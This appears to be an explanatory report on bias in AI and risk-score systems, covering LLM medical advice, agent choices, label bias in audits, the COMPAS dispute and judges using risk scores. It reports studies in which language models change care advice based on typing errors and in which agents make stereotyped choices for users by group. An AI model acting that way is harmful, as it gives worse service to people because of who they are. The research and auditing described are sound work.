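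One study looked at pain treatment, where doctors have long given less medication to patients from racial minorities. The researchers tested 24 configurations of 17 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and several open models, on six cases of their own and 50 written by clinicians. Some prompts stated the patient's race and sex, while others gave only a name. None of the 1,386 comparisons showed a significant difference after correction for multiple testing across the whole study, and differences in estimated pain were all smaller than one point on a ten-point scale.

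An earlier study using the clinicians' cases found differences in treatment with GPT-2 and GPT-3, so newer models appear to have improved on this task. The evidence is weaker for the decision to prescribe opioids. Young and Matthews could not rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points in their first study, which tested four open models. They also found that the choice of model and settings mattered far more than the patient's identity. The same White male patient received the higher opioid dose in 6% of responses from one configuration and 93% from another. Switching models could therefore change many patients' treatment, even at a hospital that had passed a fairness test.

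Results for one country or task may not apply to others. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* tested three Chinese models and found that Qwen suggested more hospital transfers for uninsured patients and less pain medication for women.

### Typing errors and tone

Changing only the way a patient writes can also change the advice a model gives. In *The Medium is the Message* (2025), Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues tested GPT-4, two versions of Llama 3 and a medical model called Palmyra-Med on 61 cancer cases and 147 health questions from Reddit. They asked the models whether the patient should manage at home, visit a clinician or receive a test or other resource. They then rewrote the messages with typing errors, extra spaces, uncertain phrases or more dramatic language, without changing the medical facts.

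On average, rewriting a message changed the advice about managing at home in 7 more of every 100 cases than simply repeating the original did. Dramatic language had the largest effect, changing the advice in about 13 more of every 100 cases. Rewriting also led to more patients being told to look after themselves when doctors thought they needed more care. This kind of error rose by about 4 percentage points on average.

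Extra spaces give the clearest evidence of a fault because they have no medical meaning, whereas tone might tell a doctor something about a patient's distress. Adding spaces changed the advice about managing at home in about 6 more cases per 100, and errors that reduced care became about 3 percentage points more common. The spaces also led to about 7% more errors for women than for men. The people harmed are likely to include those who type poorly or write in a second language, who may already have trouble getting care.

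The researchers also tested simulated conversations based on 1,333 medical cases. Changes in formatting or gender reduced diagnostic accuracy by about 7 percentage points. However, a language model did some of the rewriting and classified the answers about treatment, so some of the effect could come from its mistakes. The models tested are also old, but *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) suggests that the problem persists. It found that clinical models lose accuracy when patients tell their story in their own words, even if they don't state their race or income.

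### Agents that make everyday choices

Some language models now act as agents that carry out tasks such as booking appointments or buying things. Alexander and colleagues searched for bias in the choices such agents make across 17 areas of daily life, from childcare to government services. In each scenario, GPT-5.4 played 20 invented people from each group, defined by race, gender identity or political ideology, and chose between two reasonable actions. No scenario mentioned the characteristic being tested.

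The characters' choices differed significantly between groups in 506 scenarios. In 20 relevant scenarios, Native American and Pacific Islander characters chose formal channels, such as an online booking system, 39.9% of the time, compared with 57.4% for White, Black and Asian characters. In nearly half of all scenarios, every member of at least one group made the same choice. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-Max ordered the groups similarly in more than 92% of the 306 scenarios used to check them.

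The researchers were looking for such bias, so the count of 506 doesn't show how common it is. They tested 804 combinations of an activity and a social characteristic, and could try up to four scenarios for each. If there were no real differences, each combination would have at most about a 19% chance of producing a false positive (1 − 0.95⁴), or about 150 in total. The actual count is well above that, and the models agreed with each other, so chance is unlikely to explain most of the results. But the models were playing characters, and an agent working for a real person might behave differently.

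If it did behave this way, its choices could affect later records. Alexander and colleagues imagine an agent that assumes a Native American user prefers informal contact. It phones a clinic instead of booking online and texts a plumber instead of asking for a written estimate. The user then has fewer documents to support a complaint or an appeal. A developer who later trained a model on those records would find less information about this user and might not know that the agent's stereotype was the reason.

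The researchers also asked 500 Americans to choose which of two scenarios more deserved review. Across 8,010 choices, participants prioritized decisions with higher stakes and cases in which a whole group acted alike. The size of the difference between groups had little influence, except when the groups differed in political ideology. People often disagreed, and some accepted stereotypes that matched their own beliefs. When female characters were more likely than male ones to sound an outdoor siren at a stranger, one participant objected that this made women look fearful, while another found it realistic. Crowds can notice problems that experts miss, but their approval is weak evidence that a choice is fair.

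### What more context fixes and what it makes worse

A prompt can give a language model facts about a case that it would otherwise lack. If a note says that a patient missed an appointment because the bus route closed, the model can suggest a lift or a video call. A hospital could also explain that it sends every pneumonia patient with asthma to intensive care, a fact missing from the records in the pneumonia project. The model might then interpret these patients' low death rate correctly, though the hospital would have to test whether it did.

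But more context also gives a model more details that can affect its decision. When Karvonen and Marks added ordinary facts about a company, gaps appeared that a simpler test had not shown. *Same Facts, Different Updates* examines a related problem in medical allocation, where a model's decision can depend on whether its own earlier answer is still in the conversation. The added text may also be biased. Young and Matthews cite evidence that a single sentence of stigmatising language can make a model recommend less aggressive emergency care. A doctor who writes that a patient "claims" to be in pain adds suspicion to the file, and the model has no independent way to check it.

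It is therefore better to add specific circumstances that could change the decision than general labels, and to run the paired test with and without each addition. Young and Matthews recommend testing every configuration an institution uses. For an employer, that means testing the full prompt, including the company description and selection rules, because results from a shorter prompt may not apply to it.

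A model could pass these tests perfectly and still be biased by the rest of the record, which the tests hold fixed. Suppose two groups of patients are equally sick, but doctors have diagnosed an average of four conditions in group A and three in group B. A model that recommends extra care for patients with at least four diagnoses could give the same answer whenever a researcher swaps the names. It would still recommend less care for group B, because the undiagnosed conditions are missing from both copies of the note.

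## Testing for bias when the test data share it

Name-swapping tests miss any bias in the rest of the record, and the standard test of a prediction model can miss bias too. The developer keeps some rows out of training, then compares the model's predictions with the labels in those rows. This exposes a model that has merely memorised its training cases, but the held-out rows come from the same files as the training rows, and the same people labelled them in the same way. Barocas, Bradley and colleagues (2017), in *Big Data, Data Science, and Civil Rights*, warned that such tests fail to reveal a bias in the sample itself. They also fail to reveal bias in the labels. Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, describe a company that trains a model to predict applicants' performance reviews, then checks its fairness against other performance reviews. If managers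 underrate one group, the check treats the low ratings as correct.

A bias audit tests whether a model's outputs or errors differ between groups. Suppose two groups of 1,000 people each contain 200 offenders. Police arrest half of the offenders in group A and all of them in group B. A model flags 80% of the arrested people and 10% of everyone else.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Offenders whom police arrest | 100 (80 flagged) | 200 (160 flagged) |
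| Offenders whom police miss | 100 (10 flagged) | 0 |
| People who do not offend | 800 (80 flagged) | 800 (80 flagged) |
| True positive rate against arrests | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate against arrests | 10% | 10% |
| **True positive rate against offences** | **45%** | **80%** |
| False positive rate against offences | 10% | 10% |

An audit that uses arrests as the outcome finds equal error rates for the two groups, yet the model flags offenders in group B almost twice as often as offenders in group A. The model flags 80% of offenders who are arrested and 10% of those who are not. If police arrest a share *q* of a group's offenders, the model's true positive rate for offences in that group is therefore 0.8*q* + 0.1(1 − *q*). The data do not include *q*, so testing on more held-out rows would not reveal the disparity.

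The example assumes that police arrest only offenders. If they also arrest innocent people, the audit counts some mistaken flags as correct. The example also assumes that, among people whom police do not arrest, flags are unrelated to offending. If the model could recognise some of the offenders whom police missed, the gap would be smaller. The same arithmetic applies in medicine, with illness in place of offending and diagnosis in place of arrest. But a flag in medicine brings help, so the sick patients in group A lose out.

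Researchers can observe how biased test data hide a model's bias by adding the bias themselves. Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, trained models to outline faces in photographs after shrinking the correct outlines for some of the women. When they shrank 75% of the women's outlines instead of 50%, the gap in accuracy between men and women appeared to fall from 11.4 to 10.0 percentage points when measured against the altered outlines. Measured against the original outlines, it rose from 5.5 to 17.0 points. They call this the biased ruler effect.

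A poor reference can also create a false alarm. *False Confidence* (2026) describes an audit of a model that outlines bones in images of the neck. The audit found no statistically significant differences in 63 comparisons between groups when it checked the model's predictions against experts' outlines, but it found 11 when it checked the same predictions against another model's outlines. The two models had learned partly from the same experts' outlines, so their outlines resembled each other more than either set resembled the truth. This similarity reduced the random variation between images and made a medically trivial difference between age groups significant.

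### The dispute over COMPAS

In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined the COMPAS risk scores of 7,214 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and reported that the score was biased against Black defendants. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the main figures. Among defendants with no recorded reoffence within two years, COMPAS had rated 44.9% of Black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants high-risk. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 28.0% of Black defendants and 47.7% of white defendants low-risk.

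The developer, Northpointe, replied that the score was fair because it was calibrated, meaning that similar proportions of the defendants rated high-risk in each group later reoffended. Both sides' figures were correct. About 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white defendants had a recorded reoffence, and combining those rates with ProPublica's gives roughly the result Northpointe described.

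| Per 1,000 defendants | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded reoffence | 510 (367 rated high-risk) | 390 (204 rated high-risk) |
| No recorded reoffence | 490 (220 rated high-risk) | 610 (143 rated high-risk) |
| Share of high-risk defendants with a recorded reoffence | 63% | 59% |

If the developer had adjusted the score to give Black defendants the same error rates as white defendants, 70% of the Black defendants rated high-risk would have reoffended, compared with 59% of the white ones. A judge would then have had to interpret the same rating differently depending on the defendant's race. *This Thing Called Fairness* (2019) also describes this objection.

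No cleverer score could have satisfied both sides. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved this for average scores, and Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved a similar result for error rates. The argument for average scores is short. Let *p* be the share of a group with a recorded reoffence, *y* the average score of those people and *x* the average score of everyone else in the group. If the score is calibrated, the group's average score must equal *p*, so

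*py* + (1 − *p*)*x* = *p*, or *x* = (1 − *y*) × *p* ÷ (1 − *p*).

Balanced errors require *x* and *y* to be the same in both groups. But *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) is 1.04 when *p* is 51% and 0.64 when it is 39%, so both equations can hold only if *y* is 1 and *x* is 0, which means that the score predicts every case perfectly. An imperfect score can meet all the conditions only if the groups have the same base rate, *p*. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a score can come close to meeting all the conditions only if the data come close to one of these two cases. The result also applies to a judge's estimates.

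The proof takes the recorded outcome as given. Some people infer from the proof that the uneven error rates in Broward County were a harmless by-product of different reoffending rates. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, tested that idea by supposing that white defendants reoffended as often as Black defendants but that police caught fewer of them. For simplicity, they assumed that police made no false arrests and recorded every offence by Black defendants.

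In the table above, this would mean 120 of the 610 white defendants with no recorded reoffence had in fact reoffended. If COMPAS rated those 120 high-risk as often as the rest of the 610, it would have missed 54% of white reoffenders instead of 47.7%. If it rated them high-risk as often as the white reoffenders police caught, its false positive rate for white defendants would have been 16% instead of 23.5%. Either way, one of the gaps between white and Black defendants would grow, and no way of rating the 120 would shrink both. Equal offending would therefore make the disparity harder to excuse, but equal offending is still an assumption, as it was in World A.

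### A reanalysis in 2026

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, argue that models like COMPAS amplify the racial bias in their data, and that correcting it need not make the public less safe. They used 60,789 COMPAS scores and three methods that compare Black people with otherwise similar people. They estimate that race raised Black people's scores by 12 to 19%, although the article elsewhere describes the same figures as a gap in recidivism rates. Black people were 2.07 times as likely as others to have a high-risk rating in the data, and 2.66 times as likely in the predictions of a logistic regression they trained on it.

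To attribute the gap in scores to race, the researchers must compare people who are alike in everything else that affects the score. The researchers say they controlled for criminal history and socioeconomic status, but the variables listed in the article's appendix include neither the number of earlier arrests nor income. Suppose a score is just the number of earlier arrests, and Black defendants average three while other defendants of the same age and sex average two. Matching on age and sex would leave a one-point gap, which the method would attribute to race even though changing the race on a defendant's file would not change the score. If heavier policing caused the extra arrest, the gap would still be unfair, but the remedy would be to change how the score uses arrests.

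The evidence for amplification has a different weakness. The regression seems to have learned to predict COMPAS's own ratings, not new arrests, so the evidence compares COMPAS with an imitation of it and does not establish that COMPAS enlarged a disparity in arrest records. Some enlargement is also normal when a model turns probabilities into yes-or-no answers. If 60% of one group and 40% of another have high ratings, and a model's only input is the group, its most accurate yes-or-no rule is to rate everyone in the first group high and nobody in the second. That rule widens the gap from 20 points to 100, while the model's probabilities would have kept it at 20. This widening is a good reason to be careful with cut-offs, but it would happen with unbiased labels too.

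On Cofone and Khern-am-nuai's own measure, the model accounts for about 17% of the final gap. They put its share at 20.58%, but that is the increase as a share of the original gap.

The researchers are right that a model may predict arrests less accurately but offending better, as the earlier example with neighbourhood and past arrests illustrated. But their test does not show that this happened. They adjusted a model until it rated equal shares of each group low-risk, then checked it against records of reoffending over two years. The adjusted model rated about 98% of both groups low-risk, and any model that flags so few people will treat groups alike. It wrongly rated only 3 people high-risk, down from 90, but it rated 421 of the 441 recorded reoffenders low-risk, up from 231. The article uses "false positive" in two opposite senses, and these counts use the one that fits its tables.

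A less drastic adjustment, which aimed for equal error rates, reduced the number of people wrongly rated high-risk from 141 to 39. It also raised the number of recorded reoffenders rated low-risk from 151 to 261.

Critics of such adjustments point to base rates and public safety. Sam Corbett-Davies and colleagues attribute part of the disparity in COMPAS to Black defendants having more prior arrests, which help predict reoffending. In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017), they used the Broward County data to find the safest way of detaining 30% of defendants under each of several definitions of fairness. Meeting these definitions meant releasing some of the riskiest 30% and detaining low-risk defendants in their place. If a court releases someone with a 40% chance of committing a violent crime and instead detains someone with a 20% chance, the expected number of people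 who commit one rises by 0.2.

That calculation is right if the risk estimates are. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai reply that reliable data exist only on who gets arrested, not on who commits crimes. But without reliable data on offending, they can't show that their adjusted model predicts it better. They also want courts to focus on violent crime, where the police records from 16 states suggested that police were less likely to arrest Black offenders than white ones. A correction that assumes the opposite could increase the error. The critics' case is therefore strongest for violent crime within one city, and weakest for drug offences, where arrests depend heavily on where police look.

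Cofone and Khern-am-nuai take a better reply from other researchers, who point out that several models often predict a label about equally well but differ in how unequally they treat groups. A developer can look for the least unequal one before accepting any loss of accuracy. *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2021) argues for looking beyond the choice between formal definitions of fairness. If a high score led to a lift to court instead of jail, for instance, a false positive would do the defendant little harm.

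### What a list of important inputs leaves out

An auditor who distrusts error rates may turn to explanation tools, many of which rank inputs by how much a model's score changes when each input changes. A fact missing from the data cannot appear in the ranking, but it can affect the rank of an input that is recorded. In the same example, when past arrests were the only input, the intensity of policing accounted for more than two thirds of their weight. A ranking would correctly put past arrests at the top, but it would not show how much of their weight came from policing.

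Barocas and colleagues distinguish explaining a model's decision from explaining why the model is the way it is. To explain a decision, a tool can search for the smallest set of facts, such as two missed payments, whose removal would change the decision. Explaining the model means examining how people chose the label and the training data, which calculations on the finished model can't reveal.

A readable model still helps when the relevant fact is an input and its effect contradicts what experts expect. The asthma rule met both conditions. A model that raises the risk scores of people from a heavily policed area meets only the first. The pattern looks sensible, so nobody has a reason to question it.

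Some tools also try to diagnose what caused a disparity. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) tested one on artificial patients, so the researchers knew the cause in every case. The tool changed inputs that the auditor suspected were proxies and measured how much the scores moved. When the auditor chose the correct columns and only one problem was present, the tool identified the cause in all 144 cases. The researchers then gave it unrelated columns in 48 cases where the model did rely on misleading proxies. It reported no material disparity in 36 of them, attributed the disparity to the labels in the other 12, and gave no warning that anything was wrong. A finding of no material disparity is therefore uninformative unless the auditor also reports which columns the tool examined and why.

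The tool also performed poorly when biased labels and misleading inputs were both present. Because it could give only one answer, it identified the model as the problem in 21 cases and the labels in 27, although both were at fault every time.

### Auditing across social determinants

Roy and colleagues also used their artificial data to test an audit that went beyond race and sex. They generated 12,000 patients for each of 16 diseases and compared groups by 15 characteristics, including income, insurance, housing and transport. For each characteristic, they recorded the largest gap between any two groups in either the true positive rate or the false positive rate. The average gap was 54 percentage points for area deprivation and 51 for both income and insurance, but only 3 for sex, so an audit by sex alone would have missed nearly all of the disparity. The researchers built these inequalities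 into the data, so the sizes of the gaps are not evidence about real patients.

Roy and colleagues' findings about small groups are more likely to carry over to real audits. The gap by race averaged 27 points but was statistically significant for only 11 of the 16 diseases, while a 19-point gap by food security was significant for all 16. The smallest racial group had an average of only nine patients with the disease in the test data, too few to detect a gap reliably unless it reached about 60 points. The 11-point gap by age was never significant, but the audit could not reliably detect an age gap below 33 points. For 12 of the 15 characteristics, the average gap was smaller than the audit could reliably detect. Roy and colleagues recommend reporting the smallest detectable gap beside each result, so that readers can tell whether a nonsignificant result reflects a small gap or too small a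 sample.

Combining characteristics makes the problem worse. The average gap between groups defined by both race and insurance was 70 points, but the smallest group had about three patients with the disease, and the researchers did not test the gap for significance.

The benchmark also shows how definitions of fairness can conflict. Giving each insurance group its own cut-off narrowed the gap in error rates in all 48 runs. Recalibrating the scores separately for each group improved calibration in 33 runs but widened the gap in error rates in 28. With real records, a developer would have to choose the cut-offs using the recorded label, so any bias in the label would also affect the cut-offs.

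### Checking a small sample against the truth

The small sample suggested earlier for comparing labels is also the most convincing test of a finished model. In the medical version of the opening example, doctors have diagnosed only half of the 200 sick patients in group A. Among the group's undiagnosed patients, the model flagged 90 and did not flag 810. Suppose doctors examine a random 90 of the 810 and find that 10 are sick, then examine a random 45 of the 90 flagged patients and find that 5 are sick. Scaled up, these results imply 90 sick patients among the unflagged and 10 among the flagged. Together with the 80 diagnosed patients it flagged, the model therefore caught 90 of the 200 sick patients, or 45%. Allowing for chance in the larger sample, the true positive rate is probably between about 34% and 56%.

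In group B, doctors examine 90 of the 720 undiagnosed patients whom the model did not flag and find none sick. A common rule of thumb is that if *n* checks find no cases, the true rate could still be as high as 3 ÷ *n*, which here is 3.3%, or 24 of the 720 patients. Even then, the true positive rate in group B would be about 71%, well above the rate in group A. Examining a few hundred patients can therefore reveal a gap that testing on thousands of held-out rows would miss.

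*Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) concerns labels that an AI system assigns to documents such as job advertisements. For this kind of check, it recommends sampling separately from flagged and unflagged records within each group, and using the rule of thumb to make sure that categories with no errors so far still get checked. It also recommends hiding the outcome under study from the reviewers, because someone who can see that a job pays well may be more inclined to classify it as remote. For the same reason, doctors checking a risk score should not see the score or the earlier diagnosis. In a test on artificial data, the estimate from a pilot of 400 records was that 91% of the bias came from missed cases, compared with a correct figure of 93%.

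Courts cannot examine people for past offences, but outside data may narrow the range for *q*. If surveys suggested that police arrest between 40% and 60% of the offenders in group A, the formula would put the true positive rate for that group between 38% and 52%. This range assumes that the people in the survey resemble the people in the file, and that the model is no better than chance at flagging offenders whom police miss.

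### How wrong the labels would have to be

Sensitivity analysis means varying an assumption about unknown outcomes, as with the detained defendants. An auditor can also use it when labels are doubtful. In the opening example, the model flagged 90 of the 900 people in group A whom police did not arrest. Suppose the auditor accepts that 100 of the 900 offended but does not know how many of those 100 the model flagged.

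| Measure for group A | None of the 100 flagged | 10 flagged | 90 flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 17% | 17% | 17% |
| False positive rate | 11% | 10% | 0% |
| True positive rate | 40% | 45% | 85% |
| Share of flagged people who offended | 47% | 53% | 100% |

For the true positive rate to match group B's 80%, the model would have to flag 80 of the 100 offenders whom police missed, and only 10 of the 800 people who did not offend. A model trained on arrests is unlikely to do that. The auditor can't prove that the gap exists, but can show that denying it requires an implausible assumption.

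Fawkes and colleagues developed software that does this for many measures and kinds of bias. The user draws a diagram of how the data arose and sets a limit on how strong the bias could be, and the software calculates the range of possible results. Across 14 datasets commonly used in fairness research, even small biases could make an audit uninformative. The share of each group that a model flags was the most robust measure. Measures based on how often flagged people turn out to have the outcome, the kind that Northpointe relied on, were the least robust.

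Biased labels in the test data do not distort the share of each group that a model flags, because calculating that share does not require labels. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) presents a method for estimating differences in this share between groups without seeing inside the model. In the opening example, such an audit would show that the model flags 17% of group A and 24% of group B. It would correctly suggest that the model is harsher on group B, but it would show the same difference if group B really did offend more.

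The software can also handle cases in which an institution changes the outcome it is predicting. Fawkes and colleagues describe a bank that predicts whether borrowers will repay and separately sets their interest rates. If it charges one group more, more people in that group will default. An audit could then find the predictions accurate, because the defaults are real, and miss the bank's part in causing them. All 14 datasets had at least one of three problems: an outcome changed by the institution, a proxy label or missing people. About 60% had all three.

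### Looking for bad labels without the truth

Another approach is to look for labels that don't fit the rest of the data. Parikh and colleagues divided their images into five parts, trained a model on four, used it to predict the labels in the fifth, and repeated this until they had predictions for every image. They then marked the places where a model confidently disagreed with the label and compared how common these were in each group.

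On the face images, the method worked well when the bias was moderate. The rate of suspected errors for women rose from 3.1% with no added bias to 9.3% when a quarter of their outlines were too small, and to 15.0% when half were. The rate for men stayed around 3%. The method also correctly indicated that the women's outlines were too small, not too large. But when every woman's outline was too small, the signal weakened because the models had learned to draw women's outlines too small, so their outlines matched the labels.

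Disagreement can also occur when the labels are correct. In a set of skin images, the rate of suspected errors was 13.9% for lighter skin and 27.2% for darker skin before the researchers added any bias. The labels for darker skin may have been worse, but those images may also have been harder to outline. The method can therefore identify labels that an expert should check, but it cannot by itself prove that they are wrong.

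*Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) takes a different approach, tracing each wrong prediction back to the training examples that contributed most to it, since those may be mislabelled. The method works only for predictions that the auditor recognises as wrong, so if the test labels share the bias, the auditor could miss the errors needed to find it.

Finding label bias matters because common fairness techniques may not remove it. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) found in experiments that label bias harmed fairness considerably more than a shortage of data from the disadvantaged group. When Parikh and colleagues shrank half of the women's outlines, the true gap in accuracy was 5.5 points. Requiring the model to treat the groups equally left the gap at 5.6 or 5.7, depending on the definition of equal treatment. Teaching the model that the groups had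 different styles of outline, then asking for the men's style for everyone, cut the gap to 0.5, but this required knowing beforehand that the men's outlines were the accurate ones.

These methods were developed for images, where a model can learn what an edge looks like from correctly labelled examples. Arrest records may not provide such examples. The scores for the two districts matched their arrest rates in both worlds, so an audit of the labels would have found nothing suspicious in either world.

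## Comparing the model with human judgement

An audit can show that a model is biased without settling whether an institution should use it. If a hospital drops a biased score, somebody still has to choose which patients get extra care, and that person may be less accurate, more biased or both. The institution therefore has to compare the model with whoever would make the decision instead.

### The case for using a model

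People learn from the same distorted experience as models do. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical manager who feels threatened by very competent women and hires only women who interviewed badly. If interviews predict performance, the women at this firm will do worse than men with similar résumés. A model trained on the firm's records would underrate female applicants, and so would a new manager who had watched the firm's employees at work.

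Judges' own decisions can be biased too. *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions* uses court records from Miami and Philadelphia to study defendants whom judges only just decided to release. If judges held everyone to the same standard, these borderline defendants would have the same rearrest rate whatever their race. In an early draft of the paper, the rate was 19.8 percentage points higher for white defendants, which suggests that judges released white defendants at a level of risk that would have kept a Black defendant in jail. However, the test relies on arrests, so it would understate the difference in standards if police were quicker to arrest Black defendants for the same conduct, and overstate it if they were slower.

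A human decision is hard to examine. An applicant who suspects discrimination can ask the manager for a reason, but the manager may lie, or sincerely give a reason that had little to do with the decision. With a model, an investigator can change one fact in the application and run the model again. An investigator who has the training data, the inputs and the label (the outcome the model was trained to predict) can also repeat the training. If the new version predicts the label much better than the firm's own model, the firm either built its model carelessly or tampered with it. Retraining on other labels the firm could have used would show how much of a gap between groups comes from the choice of label.

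Kleinberg and colleagues qualify this argument. They want the law to require firms to keep the training data and every other component of a model, and they warn that discrimination could otherwise become harder to detect than it is now. Even complete records would not reveal label bias like that in the health-cost score.

### The New York bail study

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues produced the best-known estimate of what a model could add to human judgement. They trained a model on New York City arrest records to predict whether a defendant would miss court if released. They then simulated releasing defendants in order of predicted risk and compared the results with the judges' decisions. They used differences in leniency between judges to deal with selective labels.

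If the rule jailed as many people as the judges did, it would cut crime by up to 24%. Alternatively, it could jail 42% fewer people with no increase in crime. In a city that jails 260 of every 1,000 defendants, it would then jail about 150.

Black and Hispanic people made up nine in ten of those in jail, so they would gain most from a smaller jail population, but the rule would not necessarily treat groups more equally. Suppose judges jail 30% of Black defendants and 20% of white defendants. Cutting both rates by 42% would leave 17.4% and 11.6%. The gap would shrink from 10 points to about 6, but Black defendants would still be one and a half times as likely to go to jail. The researchers also simulated rules that limited racial disparities, and found that a court could reduce the disparities and still keep most of the gain.

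"Crime" in the headline figures means failing to appear in court, because New York law required judges to consider only the risk of flight. This protects the figures from uneven policing, although not everyone who misses a court date is fleeing. The simulated rule also reduced other outcomes, including violent crime, but those results depend on arrests.

The label may also omit something that judges care about, which the researchers call omitted-payoff bias. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, give a likely example. Judges are often lenient with young defendants because they consider them less to blame, although young people reoffend more. A simulation that counts only missed court dates or arrests treats this leniency as a prediction error. The New York figures are therefore best read as what a court could gain if preventing those outcomes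 were its only aim and it always followed the model.

The size of a model's advantage also depends on the test. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* discusses an experiment in which 400 people recruited online each read 50 short descriptions of real defendants. They predicted reoffending with 62% accuracy, compared with 65% for COMPAS. When the researchers repeated the experiment, they got almost the same result, but algorithms did better than people on three other datasets. The gap was especially large when participants did not learn after each case whether they had been right, and judges seldom get such immediate feedback.

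### The case against prediction

A more basic objection is that many decisions should not rest on predictions about individuals at all. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) defines predictive optimization as using machine learning to predict a person's future and basing a decision about that person on the prediction. It argues that systems that do this should be presumed illegitimate until their developers show otherwise.

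Wang and colleagues found no real case in which an accurate forecast is all a decision-maker needs, because the best action always depends on what the action would change. They were replying to defenders of prediction, who compare these decisions to carrying an umbrella, where a forecast is enough because the umbrella has no effect on the rain. Suppose one defendant has a 50% chance of missing court because he means to flee, and another has a 40% chance because she has no car. A lift would cut her risk to 10% and leave his unchanged. A risk score ranks him first, but it does not show that a lift would help only her. To learn that, the court would have to estimate each person's risk with and without a lift.

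The decision can also cause the outcome the model predicted. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that setting higher bail can make a defendant more likely to reoffend. If a court sets high bail because of a high score, later arrests may seem to confirm the score.

People can also disagree about what the outcome means. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which a Pennsylvania county uses to help decide which families to investigate, is meant to identify child maltreatment, but its label is placement in foster care or repeated referrals within two years. Those events result from the decisions of officials and neighbours, who may disagree with a family about whether a bare fridge is a sign of neglect or poverty. A better label would not settle that disagreement, which is about what the county should count as maltreatment.

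The critics also imagine a state that replaces its minimum driving age with a prediction of each teenager's accident risk. In this example, neighbourhood and wealth predict accidents, so poorer teenagers are at a disadvantage. Families cannot plan for when their child will qualify, and a teenager the state refuses has no useful way to appeal. An age limit is cruder, but everyone can understand it and will eventually reach it.

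To test their argument, Wang and colleagues reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 possible examples of such systems and studied eight in detail. They identified seven flaws and found at least partial evidence of each in all eight. One flaw is that people's futures are hard to predict. The health technology company Epic claimed that its model for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, scored 0.76 to 0.83 on a measure where guessing gets 0.5, but a later study found a score of 0.63. Another flaw is that training data often come from somewhere other than where the system is used. In some areas that used the Public Safety Assessment, a pretrial score, violent reoffending was less than a tenth as common as in the score's training data, so courts detained too many people.

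Several of these flaws also affect human judgement. A judge has to guess what a defendant will do, and a social worker's idea of maltreatment may be just as contested as a model's. Showing that a model is flawed therefore does not show that current practice is better. The critics' case is strongest when the prediction leads to punishment and the institution could instead reduce the risk for everyone at low cost. It is weaker when a hospital has 100 places in a useful programme and 1,000 patients who might benefit, because somebody has to choose, and choosing at random or by who complains most has drawbacks too.

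### Judges who receive a score

Most institutions give the model's output to a person who makes the final decision, hoping that this reviewer will supply context that the records lack. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) points out that some institutions give the reviewer only a prediction, while others add a recommended action. Research on one arrangement may not apply to the other.

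A change in Kentucky helps separate the effect of a risk score from the effect of a recommendation based on it. Judges there could already find out whether a points score put a defendant at low, moderate or high risk. In June 2011, without changing the score, the state began recommending that judges set no money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reports that judges had released only 32% of those defendants without money bail in the months before the change, and that such decisions then rose by about half.

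Before the new law required judges to consider the risk levels, some may have ignored them. After allowing for this, Albright estimates that the recommendation itself increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40% in borderline cases. Decisions also became more lenient for people charged with minor offences who had no risk factors, even though their low scores gave judges no new information. A likely explanation is that the recommendation lets judges share the blame with the legislature if a released defendant commits a crime.

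But judges still rejected many recommendations. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) calculated that Kentucky's release rate would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had always complied, but it actually rose by 4. (Defendants can also get out by paying bail, so requiring bail less often does not increase releases by the same amount.) Albright reported in earlier slides that judges departed from the lenient recommendation more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same score.

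Virginia adopted a risk score to divert low-risk people convicted of nonviolent crimes from jail and prison. Stevenson and Doleac compared people just either side of the cut-off, who were almost identical except for the recommendation. Those who narrowly qualified for diversion were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. But judges diverted fewer than half of all the people recommended for diversion. Overall, the incarceration rate did not change, and there was no robust evidence that reoffending fell.

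Judges' discretion protected young defendants and may have harmed Black defendants. The score raised incarceration of defendants under 23 by 4 points relative to older defendants, but full compliance would have raised it by 15. There was no evidence that racial disparities changed statewide, but they grew in the courts that responded most to the score, partly because judges were more lenient with high-scoring white defendants than with Black defendants who had the same score. In the published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that strict compliance would have reduced incarceration but led to longer sentences for young people. A court that wants to be lenient with young defendants could make that its policy instead of leaving it to each judge.

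### Reviewers who follow bad advice

A reviewer can also fail by agreeing too readily. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people, not specifically recruiters, to choose three of five candidates for interview in each of several simulated searches. The candidates being compared were men with work histories of similar quality, whose names and memberships signalled their race. Participants chose with no AI recommendations, with neutral ones, or with ones that favoured one race moderately or completely, and most saw several of these conditions.

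Without AI recommendations, or with neutral ones, people chose White and non-White candidates at about the same rate. When the recommendations were biased, people's choices shifted towards whichever race the recommendations favoured. Under the most extreme bias, people followed the recommendations about 90% of the time. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) notes that even people who can recognise the bias do not fully resist it. Human review did little to correct the tool here, and people made worse decisions with it than they would have made on their own.

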